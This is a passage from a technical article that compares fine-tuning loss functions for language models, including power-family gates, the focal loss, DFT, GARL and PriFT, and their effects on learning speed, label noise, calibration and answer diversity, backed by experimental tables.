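The formula for dp/dt does not depend on whether the target is true. If the model initially gives a target a probability of 0.0001, learning it takes 8.5 units of time with the log loss and 9,998 with the loss 1 − p, whether the target corrects the model's error or is itself a wrong label. A gate therefore slows the fitting of a wrong label and the correction of a confident error by the same factor when both start from the same probability.

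A gate can still help if wrong labels tend to start out less probable than right ones. Suppose that the right answers in a dataset start at 0.1 and the wrong ones at 0.0001. With the log loss, the model learns the right answers after 1.6 units and the wrong ones after 8.5, about five times as long. With 1 − p, the times are 8 and 9,998, so the developer has much more time to stop training before the model learns the wrong answers. Stopping then would also leave the model's confident errors uncorrected wherever the right answer started at 0.0001.

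Lin and Ie also consider a question that comes up repeatedly with a fraction ε of its labels wrong. The model starts out nearly sure of the truth and gives the false answer a small probability w. The time the false answer takes to gain ground grows as log(1/w)/ε with the log loss and as $w^{-\alpha}/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ for α between 0 and 1. These are the earlier times divided by ε, because only that fraction of the labels give the false answer. At α = 1 the false answer never gains ground if ε is below one half, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

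Right labels can outvote a wrong one only if they are on the same question, or on questions similar enough to move the same weights. Fine-tuning datasets seldom repeat a question, so a wrong label may have no competition, and the loss 1 − p then only delays learning it. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) shows that image classifiers trained with a loss of this type eventually fitted the wrong labels too, given a constant learning rate and long enough training. Examples that the model has learned well contribute little to the gradient, so the wrong ones come to dominate it. In the same experiments, changing only the learning rate made the log loss resist noise. Some of the robustness of prior-leaning losses therefore comes from learning slowly and ending training before the model fits the wrong labels.

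### Models that start from almost nothing

Lin and Ie tested the predicted times on FinQA (calculations from financial reports), HotPotQA (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs) and MuSiQue (questions that need a chain of facts). The data supplied only final answers, so the models had to write their own reasoning. Here p is the probability of the reference answer, summed over every line of reasoning the model might write. As in the derivation of DFT, reinforcement learning that rewards only exact matches maximises p, so it corresponds to α = 1.

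Nobody can compute that total exactly. Lin and Ie's method, GARL, samples 16 or 32 lines of reasoning per question and averages the probability of the reference answer after each one to estimate p. It then divides the reinforcement learning gradient by that average raised to the power 1 − α. Lin and Ie compared GARL with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several complete responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

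To make the start hard, they gave the models no instructions and no description of the answer format. In the first training batch for each benchmark, the estimate of p for Qwen 3 0.6B was at most 10⁻⁸ on every question. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt, in per cent:

| Model | Method | FinQA | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | GRPO; GARL with α = 1, 0.75 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
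| | GARL, α = 0.25 | 30.5 | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| | GARL, log loss | 21.9 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | GRPO; GARL with α = 1 or 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, α = 0.15 | 45.0 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| | GARL, log loss | 38.4 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | GRPO; GARL with α = 1 or 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, α = 0.5 | 43.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| | GARL, α = 0.25 | 45.2 | 65.5 | 50.6 |
| | GARL, log loss | 33.8 | 60.0 | 51.9 |

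Slow growth from a tiny p explains GRPO's zeros better than its lack of a gradient when every attempt fails. GARL always has a gradient, since the reference answer has some probability after any line of reasoning, yet at α = 1 it failed just as completely. Starting from p = 10⁻⁸, the formula gives a learning time of about 18 units for the log loss, 395 for α = 0.25, 20,000 for α = 0.5 and 100 million for α = 1. The smallest model went from success to failure somewhere between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5.

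The dividing line was different for the other two models. Lin and Ie attribute this to different starting probabilities. That is plausible, but the 8B model also had a different learning rate and fewer samples per question, and most runs used a single random seed.

The log loss started learning fastest, but a small positive α gave better final results in eight of the nine comparisons. Dividing by a small, noisy estimate of p biases the gradient, and the bias grows as α approaches 0. The exception was Gemma on MuSiQue, where the run with α = 0.25 started learning only at step 250 of 312, while the log loss run had started by step 50.

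A developer can also raise p₀ by telling the model what to do. With instructions, the smallest model started at 18.3 per cent on HotPotQA, and GRPO raised that to 48.5. On FinQA with instructions, GARL scored between 29.6 and 32.0 whichever α Lin and Ie used, as one would expect once the right answer is no longer very improbable. On the other two benchmarks, GARL with instructions and α below 1 improved and then collapsed, usually to zero accuracy. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth prevented this for two passes through the data, but on HotPotQA the model still collapsed when training continued for four.

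To test the other half of the symmetry, Lin and Ie replaced 20 per cent of the FinQA training answers with answers from other examples, then retrained the smallest model without instructions. With the log loss, its score fell by 6.3 points on a single attempt, 7.3 on the best of 16 attempts and 6.2 on a majority vote. With α = 0.25, it fell by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Each corrupted run used one seed, but the clean runs at α = 0.25 varied by less than a point between seeds, so a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The test could not include the loss 1 − p, because the model never learned the task with it. The noise was also of an easy kind, since the model has little reason to find an answer to another question probable, whereas it may be prone to the same mistakes as a human annotator.

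### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. The usual reason, given in the practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), is that reinforcement learning needs attempts worth grading. Lin and Ie's account can be used to estimate how much the order matters. Fine-tuning on a worked solution applies the log loss to the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, which is never higher than the answer's total probability. The standard order is therefore a switch from α = 0 (the log loss) to α = 1 (1 − p). Suppose an answer starts at a probability of 0.0001 and the switch comes at 0.1. The log loss takes 6.9 units of time to reach 0.1, and 1 − p takes 8 more to reach 0.5, for a total of about 15. In the opposite order, 1 − p takes 9,990 units just to reach 0.1.

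Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, compared the standard order with methods that blend or alternate the two kinds of training. They first fixed two bugs in common training software that had weakened the supervised stage in many earlier comparisons, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. The standard order then scored 57.0 on mathematics with that model, against 53.2 for the best blended method. With Llama 3.1 8B, which saw much less mathematics in pretraining, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. Llama began reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60 per cent after fine-tuning, but near zero with the blended methods. The learning times predict a wider gap on the weaker model. However, the blended scores for Llama came from earlier papers that used a simpler prompt, so the 22-point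 difference may not be due to the order alone.

Training can also shift gradually from the log loss to reinforcement learning. In *UFT*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025) show the model the opening part of a worked solution as a hint, apply the log loss to that part and reinforcement learning to the rest, and shorten the hint until none is left. They prove that with B options at each of H steps, any method based on reinforcement learning alone will on some problems need at least $B^H/4$ attempts to reach a 50 per cent success rate, whereas the number their method needs can grow only as a power of H. With the hints but without the log loss, small models did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and adding the log loss brought them level. The hints made success more frequent, but the models also needed the log loss's strong push on improbable tokens to learn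 anything new.

Lin and Ie claim that a further benefit of the standard order is that the reinforcement learning stage stops the model from fitting wrong labels. The evidence is mixed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a checker that makes random mistakes and finds a sharp threshold. Training eliminates wrong answers as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but beyond that threshold wrong answers come to dominate. This is the outvoting result again, and it depends on the mistakes being random. A wrong reference answer is wrong on every attempt, so that question gets no correct verdicts to outvote the mistakes.

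*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested fixed mistakes of this kind. Earlier work had reported that reinforcement learning does almost as well with wrong answers as with right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. After they removed those, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers alone gave accuracy 8 to 10 per cent lower than training on clean data. Real annotation errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced the wrong mathematical answers, so it already assigned them fairly high probability, and a loss that relies on the prior offers little protection against such answers.

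Using random integers as answers did even more harm and left the model worse than before training. The loss 1 − p should limit the effect of such improbable targets. This may have failed because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so a single accidental match among 16 attempts counts about four times as much as it would without that division.

### Changing α during training

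A switch from α = 0 to α = 1 is the crudest possible schedule. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, tried a smooth one on image classifiers, raising α in a straight line from about 0.6 to 1.5. Their reasoning was that networks first learn the patterns that most examples share and only later memorise individual wrong labels, so the loss should fit the data readily at the start and become more sceptical afterwards. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they replaced labels at random and measured accuracy on clean test images:

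| Labels resampled | Log loss | Fixed α = 0.7 | α rising from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 8.5 | 22.2 | 30.9 |

At the lower noise level, most of the gain came from using a positive α at all, and the schedule added 2 points. At the higher level, the schedule added almost 9. The schedule did not beat the log loss on every kind of noise. On the ten-class version of the dataset, when 40 per cent of the labels in certain classes were consistently wrong (cats labelled as dogs, for example), the log loss scored 75.0, the rising α 72.2 and a fixed α 58.8. Consistent mistakes form a shared pattern, so a network learns them early, before α has risen enough to prevent this.

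The starting value of α = 0.6 would not carry over to language models. A classifier with 100 classes starts at a probability of about 0.01, and the formula then gives a learning time of 24 units at α = 0.6. It gives about 105,000 units for a starting probability of 10⁻⁸, as in Lin and Ie's hardest setting, so a schedule there would have to begin much closer to the log loss. Lin and Ie suggest doing that and then raising α to 1 as the model improves, but they kept α fixed in all of their own runs. TALR is already somewhat similar, because its α rises during training.

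Such a schedule is hard to time because one α applies to the whole dataset, while different examples become probable at different times. An answer that has reached a probability of only 0.001 when α becomes 1 needs another 998 units to get to 0.5, and in practice the model will not learn it. Delaying the change in α lets the model learn that answer, but it also gives the log loss time to fit any wrong label that started from the same probability. A schedule can favor the right answer over the wrong label only if the right answer's probability rises faster for some other reason, most likely because the answer follows a pattern that also appears in other examples. That is less likely for an isolated fact, such as the name of a small town's mayor.

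## How these losses change the model's confidence

Weighting examples by the model's confidence affects the probabilities it ends up with, as well as how fast it learns them. Suppose a question appears many times in a dataset, with one answer in 60 per cent of the labels and another in 40 per cent. After enough training with the log loss, a model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With the loss 1 − p, the probability of the first answer approaches 1. That certainty is justified if only the first answer is right and the other labels are annotators' mistakes, but it is a fault if both answers are acceptable.

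### Proper losses and calibration error

A loss is proper if its average over the labels is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other prediction gives a higher average. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) describes an input that appears 100 times in a training set, 80 times with a positive label and 20 times with a negative one. For this input, every strictly proper loss, including the log loss, has its lowest average when the model predicts a 0.8 probability of the positive label. The "true" probabilities in this definition are the frequencies of the labels in the data, including any incorrect labels.

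The gate determines whether a loss is proper. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of labels that give token k, $p_k$ the model's probability for that token, and g(p) the gate. A label that gives token k raises its logit by $g(p_k)(1-p_k)$, and a label that gives some other token y lowers it by $g(p_y)\,p_k$. Training settles when these movements cancel on average for every token, which requires

$$\pi_k\, g(p_k) = p_k \sum_y \pi_y\, g(p_y), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_k \propto \pi_k\, g(p_k).$$

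With a constant gate, the learned probabilities match the label frequencies. With any other gate, the tokens with larger gates get probabilities above their label frequencies. If there are at least three possible tokens, only a constant gate makes the probabilities match for every set of frequencies, so the log loss and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper losses that depend on p alone.

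A hard threshold can cause a large distortion. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and 15 per cent of the labels give a second answer. As the model learns the frequencies, the probability of the second answer falls towards 0.15. Once it drops below 0.2, those labels stop contributing, and the remaining 85 per cent push that probability down to zero.

Unlike properness, which is a property of the loss, calibration is a property of the trained model. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the predictions. If one bin holds 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.65, the error is 0.6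 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A low error does not mean the confidence is informative, because a model that is right 70 per cent of the time could score zero by always reporting 0.7.

Even a proper loss can produce a badly calibrated model. The true probabilities minimize a proper loss on average over repeated labels for the same context, but a fine-tuning dataset seldom repeats a context. When a context has only one label, the log loss is lowest if the model gives that label a probability of 1, even if it was one of several good possibilities. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason why neural networks become overconfident. A gate's distortion either adds to that overconfidence or partly offsets it.

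### How the power family sharpens predictions

The power family's gate is $p^\alpha$. Putting it into the condition above gives, for α below 1,

$$p_k = \frac{\pi_k^{1/(1-\alpha)}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{1/(1-\alpha)}}.$$

Lin and Ie prove that this is the only minimum and that, for α from 0 to 1, the range they consider, only the log loss is proper. At α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so label shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which normalize to 0.69 and 0.31. At α = 1 and above, the minimum puts all the probability on the most frequent answer.

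The table gives the probability that a model learns for the more frequent of two answers. The last column is for the focal loss, which distorts this probability in the opposite direction.

| Share of labels | Log loss | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.69 |
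| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.994 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.85 |

Sampling from a model at temperature 1 − α has the same effect, since it divides every logit by 1 − α. A model that has reached the minimum for α = 0.5 therefore behaves like a log-loss model at temperature 0.5 when it is sampled at temperature 1. Below α = 1, the change can in principle be reversed by sampling at temperature 1/(1 − α), which is 2 in this case, to restore the label frequencies. At α = 1, sampling temperature can't restore them, because the less frequent answers have zero probability.

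Testing the log-loss models in *Beyond Log Likelihood* at several temperatures would take little compute and would show how much of the advantage of the 1 − p loss on mathematics comes from sharpening alone.

Lin and Ie's experiments contain evidence of sharpening in language models. Besides accuracy on a single attempt, they measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. A model that spreads its probability over several answers gains more from extra attempts than one that keeps repeating its favourite. These are the results for Gemma 4 E4B, in per cent:

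| Loss | FinQA, one attempt | FinQA, best of 16 | HotPotQA, one attempt | HotPotQA, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 33.8 | 71.2 | 60.0 | 80.2 |
| α = 0.25 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| α = 0.5 | 43.7 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 75.7 |

Across Lin and Ie's three models and three benchmarks, the gap between single-attempt and best-of-16 accuracy was always smaller with the best-scoring positive α than with the log loss. Some of that narrowing comes from the rise in single-attempt accuracy. But on FinQA, in single-seed runs, the best-of-16 score was 8 points lower with α = 0.5 than with the log loss, so the model trained with α = 0.5 missed some questions that the log-loss model got right within 16 attempts. Lin and Ie suggest that the same sharpening explains why reinforcement learning, which corresponds to α = 1, narrows the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts.

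The choice of α also affects how evenly a model performs across examples. Suppose one model gives two targets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives both 0.5. The average log loss is 1.20 for the first model and 0.69 for the second, so log loss strongly favours the even result. The loss 1 − p averages 0.5 for both, so raising the lower probability and reducing the higher one by the same amount doesn't improve it. Above α = 1, the uneven result has the lower loss.

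### When sharpening is the right thing to do

If the labels disagree because some are random mistakes, sharpening brings the model closer to the truth. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels on a repeated question give the same false answer. By Lin and Ie's formula, the trained model gives that answer a probability of 0.2 under the log loss, about 0.06 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 1.

The result reverses when the mistake is the more common answer. If 60 per cent of annotators answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the rest answer Canberra, the log loss leaves Canberra with a probability of 0.4, while the loss 1 − p eventually reduces it to zero. Sharpening also does harm when labels differ because several answers are acceptable. If two openings for a letter are equally polite and one is slightly more common, a model trained with 1 − p learns to always write the more common one. This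 matters little on a mathematics test, where the wording doesn't count, but it makes the model's writing less varied. Users can also no longer tell from its probabilities which answers are in doubt.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that appears to rule out any such distortion. It says that the true probabilities minimise the average power loss for any α, and that the minimum equals a quantity called Tsallis entropy. The 60/40 split is enough to refute this. At α = 1, a model that reports the truth has an average loss of

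$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48,$$

whereas a model that is certain of the more frequent answer has a loss of 0 on 60 per cent of the labels and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.40. The proof in their appendix is for a different loss, with an extra term:

$$\frac{1 - (1+\alpha)\,p^\alpha + \alpha \sum_k p_k^{1+\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

That loss is proper. At α = 1, predicting the true probabilities still gives an expected loss of 0.48, but predicting with certainty now gives 0.80. The experiments used the gate $p^\alpha$, which belongs to the version without the extra term, so the theorem does not apply to the trained models. The accuracy results do not depend on the theorem.

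The corrected loss is interesting in its own right. At α = 1 it is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, counting the labelled token as 1 and every other token as 0. Its push on the target is

$$2p\left[(1-p)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2\right].$$

With two possible answers, this is 4p(1 − p)², or 0.039 for a target with probability 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the log loss. So a loss can be proper and still do very little to correct a confident error. Developers can protect a model's prior from improbable labels without making its confidence all-or-nothing, but the model will still learn improbable answers slowly because the factor p remains.

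### The focal loss

Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced the focal loss in 2017 for finding objects in pictures. A detector classifies many thousands of candidate regions in each picture, nearly all of which are background. Each easy background region has a small log loss, but together they can outweigh the few regions that contain an object. The focal loss shrinks the contribution of the easy regions:

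$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p.$$

With γ = 2, focal loss reduces a region's log loss to 1 per cent of its value if the correct label has probability 0.9, and to 81 per cent if it has probability 0.1. At γ = 0, focal loss equals log loss.

Differentiating gives the gate

$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p.$$

| | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.1 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.9 |
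|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

At γ = 2, the focal loss pushes a target with probability 0.1 about 380 times as hard as one with probability 0.9, compared with nine times for the log loss. Li and colleagues therefore class the focal loss as more prior-averse than the log loss. They also write that it can push improbable targets substantially harder than the log loss does, but at γ = 2 its push is never more than about 22 per cent larger. Nearly all of the difference comes from its much weaker push on targets that the model already predicts well.

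Focal loss gives improbable targets a greater share of the training. This is useful in an object detector, where the hard regions are mostly objects that the model needs to learn. In fine-tuning data, however, the improbable targets also include wrong labels and harmless variations in wording. If 20 per cent of the labels on a repeated question give the same false answer, a model trained with focal loss ends up assigning that answer a probability of 0.37.

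This flattening occurs because training settles where the upward and downward movements in the model's probabilities cancel. Suppose 90 per cent of the labels give one answer and 10 per cent another. With γ = 2, the model settles at probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31, where the gate is 0.25 for the likelier answer and 0.98 for the other. The movements cancel there because the products 0.9 × 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.98 are in the same ratio as 0.69 and 0.31.

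Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0, but that minimizing it still ranks the answers correctly, so in theory it does not reduce accuracy. The learned probability of the model's top answer is too low whenever it is between 0.5 and 1. When there are many possible answers, it can also be too high. For γ = 2, this happens when the top answer's learned probability is below about 0.1, because the gate rises with p in that range. A language model often has no candidate above 0.1 when it begins an open-ended sentence, so the focal loss would make it underconfident at some positions and overconfident at others.

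The distortion follows a known formula, so it can be reversed. Charoenphakdee and colleagues divide each learned probability by its gate and rescale the results to add up to one, which turns the 0.69 above back into 0.9. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data, cannot do this exactly. In a test on artificial data with known probabilities, temperature scaling left a large gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which the formula almost eliminated.

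### Using the focal loss to improve calibration

The focal loss is not proper, but it sometimes gives better-calibrated models. Mukhoti and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers trained with it could have a lower calibration error than those trained with the log loss, without any correction after training. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain this as two errors cancelling, since a large network that overfits its training labels becomes overconfident and the focal loss lowers its confidence.

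Their own experiments support that explanation. They trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and looked for the γ with the lowest calibration error:

| Network | Training data | Best γ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | All | 0 |
| 20 layers | All | 1 |
| 110 layers | All | 2 |
| 110 layers | One tenth | 3 |

Networks that could overfit more easily needed a higher γ to be well calibrated. The correction formula followed the same pattern. It improved calibration on SVHN, a larger set of pictures of house numbers, but worsened it on CIFAR-10, where it removed an underconfidence that had been offsetting the effects of overfitting. With label smoothing, which already reduces overconfidence by replacing the target of 1 with a slightly lower number, every increase in γ made calibration worse. On most of 30 further datasets, the focal loss gave worse calibration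 than the log loss.

The focal loss improves calibration only if γ matches the amount of overfitting, which varies with the data and grows during training. AdaFocal, which Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley proposed in 2022, therefore adjusts γ during training. Unlike a fixed gate, it groups predictions by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group on held-out data. It raises γ where the model is overconfident and lowers it where the model is underconfident. In the underconfident case, it can also switch to a weighting that favours probable targets.

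These experiments were on image classifiers. A freshly pretrained language model is already fairly well calibrated when fine-tuning starts, so the focal loss would probably make it underconfident at first and help only once it began to overfit. A heavily trained assistant that is already overconfident could benefit more. However, most of the gradient would still come from targets to which the model assigns low probability, and if the labels are noisy, the harm could outweigh the improvement in calibration.

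### Training directly for calibration

Some methods for language models make calibration part of the objective instead of relying on a gate to produce it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) deals with overconfidence after training on human preferences. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the model again on questions from the relevant subject. Where further gains in accuracy would worsen calibration, they add a penalty for calibration error to the loss.

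In reinforcement learning, the usual reward for correctness is the same whether the model was nearly sure of its answer or guessing. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the model write down a confidence c with its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -c^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

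If an answer has probability s of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals s, and that highest average is s². Because s² rises with s, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

Not every proper loss has that second property. If the penalty is the log loss on the stated confidence, a model that accurately states its chance s of being right gets an average reward of s + s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s), which is −0.19 when s is 0.5. The model could get 0 instead by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. It would get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly whenever its best available answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer.

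RLCR trains the confidence score the model writes down, which is separate from the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. The correctness part of the reward still sharpens those token probabilities, just as the loss 1 − p does. A model could therefore give the same answer on nearly every attempt and still state a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6. Any gate in later fine-tuning would use the token probability and so treat that answer as almost certain.

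### Confidence that changes its own weight

Training with a confidence-based gate changes the model's confidence, which in turn changes the gate at the next step. In TALR, α rises as the loss falls. The same happens in Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), in which Wang and colleagues set α for each token to the sum of the squared probabilities in the model's prediction. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the average α started at 0.65, reached 0.75 within four steps and levelled off near 0.95. On the figfont puzzles, it rose from about 0.04 to 0.45.

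Wang and colleagues see the change in α during training as a smooth shift from learning new material to refining what the model knows. But under the power family's formula, the loss changes greatly during that shift. If 60 per cent of the labels give one answer, training with α fixed at 0.65 leads the model to give that answer a probability of 0.76, while fixing α at 0.95 raises the probability to more than 0.999. The average α also hides large differences between tokens, since DEFT's α is high where the model is already sure and low where it is not.

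Because α changes with the prediction in DEFT, the same data and loss can give different results depending on how confident the model is at the start. With only two possible answers, DEFT sets α to p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the first answer. Suppose again that 60 per cent of the labels give the first answer. If p starts below about 0.89, training settles at 0.74. If p starts above that, α is so high that the other 40 per cent of the labels can't stop p from rising to 1. If the first answer has more than about 61 per cent of the labels, the model ends up certain wherever it starts. Real fine-tuning stops long before these limits, but it moves the model in the same direction.

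The feedback can also mislead developers who choose a loss by measuring the mean target probability on the training data, because minimising 1 − p maximises that mean. After one round of training with 1 − p, the model will seem to have a strong prior on the data, whether it has learned the subject or only become surer of its most likely answers. A developer who repeats the measurement before a second round on similar data will probably choose 1 − p again, even if the model's confidence now exceeds its accuracy. Comparing confidence with accuracy on held-out questions before each round would show whether this has happened.

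## Taking the weight from the starting model or the current one

A developer can break this feedback by computing every weight before training, from a frozen copy of the starting model. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, do this with the weight from DFT. They still multiply each token's log loss by the target's probability, but they use its probability under the starting model, p₀, throughout training. The push on the target changes from p(1 − p) to

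$$p_0(1-p).$$

The two weights give the same push at the first step and different ones afterwards. Suppose a target token's probability starts at 0.1 and updates for other tokens lower it to 0.001. DFT's push on the target falls from 0.09 to 0.001, so it does almost nothing to raise the probability again. With the frozen weight, the push rises from 0.09 to 0.1.

DFT learns a target faster than a frozen weight does when the target's probability is rising, because DFT's weight rises with that probability. In Lin and Ie's single-example calculation, a target that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.5 after 98 units of time with DFT and after log(50)/0.01, or 391, with the frozen weight. So if frozen weights help a model learn improbable targets, they must do so by limiting the damage from other updates.

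### How the current model's weights drift

Wang and colleagues looked for such damage while training LLaMA-2-7B, an older model, with DFT on 10,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. They tracked the probabilities of response tokens in 64 held-out examples. Early in training, the correlation between the current and starting probabilities fell to about 0.8, and the average gap between them grew to about 0.18. They also sorted the tokens into five equal groups by starting probability. The median probability rose almost to 1 in the groups that started highest, but fell towards zero in those that started lowest, so the tokens there lost their weight as well. The log loss produced a weaker version of the same divergence, which suggests that DFT amplifies an effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

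Freezing a reference model doesn't help if it has already drifted from the original model. Wang and colleagues trained several reference models with DFT on different numbers of examples and froze them. They used each one to weight the training of a fresh copy of the original model on a separate 10,000 examples. The original model was the best reference. A reference fine-tuned on only 2,000 examples gave clearly worse results, and references fine-tuned on many more gave worse results than taking the weights from the model being trained. References trained with the log loss did less harm. In a related test on mathematics, they took the weights from a moving average of the model being trained. Slower averages generally worked better, but none beat the starting model.

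They conclude that the reference must preserve the pretrained distribution, but their results on code suggest that earlier fine-tuning may be harmless as long as the model being trained has had it too. The starting model in that test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been extensively fine-tuned, and its frozen probabilities still worked well as weights. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 51.8 per cent before training, 43.9 after training with the log loss and 55.3 after training with frozen weights. A poor match between model and reference could also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse with weights from a related 7-billion-parameter model than with its own. But a reference specialised in mathematics slightly improved a general-purpose model of the same size, so the best reference is not always the model itself.

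### Weighting by probability or by rank

The rule above is called PriFT-prob. A second rule, PriFT-mass, adds up the starting model's probabilities for all tokens that are no more probable than the target, including the target. The target gets the full log loss if the total is at least 0.5 and no loss otherwise.

Suppose the starting model gives five candidates probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. Adding each candidate's probability to those of all less likely candidates gives totals of 1, 0.7, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.1. PriFT-mass gives either of the top two its full push, whereas PriFT-prob would multiply it by 0.3 or 0.25. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, only the top candidate qualifies. PriFT-mass therefore allows fast learning where the starting model was undecided, but if that model was sure of Sydney, the label Canberra gets no push, however long training lasts.

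Both rules need one extra pass of the starting model over the data and one stored number per token. This adds about a sixth to the computation for a training run with two passes through the data.

### Where new knowledge sits

To compare the two sources of weights under the same rules, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on half of the MedMCQA tokens at a time, using either the current model or the frozen starting model to select them. Average accuracy on three medical benchmarks was 31.4% before this training and 33.4% after training on all tokens with the log loss.

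| Tokens used | Chosen by the current model | Chosen by the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| More probable half | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Less probable half | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| Higher-entropy half | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Lower-entropy half | 24.3 | 27.4 |

Selecting with the starting model gave better results in all four rows, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. With that selection, training on only the more probable half left the model slightly worse than before training, so any gain came from the less probable half, where one would expect to find medical facts the model hadn't learned. In the mathematical experiment in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, by contrast, training on the most probable tenth of tokens gave the best scores, but that model had already learned a great deal of mathematics and mainly needed to become more reliable.

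PriFT-prob gives improbable tokens the least weight, yet it scored 35.8, level with training on the less probable half. The two results are compatible because much of PriFT-prob's push also goes to the less probable half. Its push starts out the same as DFT's, which is small for nearly certain tokens and largest for those of middling probability. Tokens of middling probability may be the most useful. Training on the less probable half without its most improbable tokens would test this.

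These differences are small, and all the scores are close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the gain could come from learning how to answer the questions rather than from new medical knowledge. With 100,000 training examples the gaps were larger, with scores of 33.5 for the log loss, 31.6 for DFT, 38.1 for PriFT-prob and 42.0 for PriFT-mass. PriFT-mass's lead over PriFT-prob suggests that some useful medical terms had low probabilities only because the model split its probability among several terms.

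### Keeping more ways to solve a problem

On mathematics, the main benefit of frozen weights was in the range of problems a model could solve with repeated attempts. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 solutions and sampled 16 answers to each test problem:

| Method | Average of single attempts | Best of 16 (Pass@16) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.0 | 64.1 |
| Log loss | 23.5 | 55.5 |
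| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7 | 68.6 |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 |

PriFT-prob differs from DFT only in taking the weight from the frozen starting model instead of the current one, and it scored 14.76 points higher on Pass@16. About ten of those points came from problems that the starting model could already solve but could no longer solve after DFT. The gap averaged 13.5 points over three random seeds. It was still at least 10 points after Wang and colleagues rescaled the weights to average 1, so a difference in effective learning rate does not explain it.

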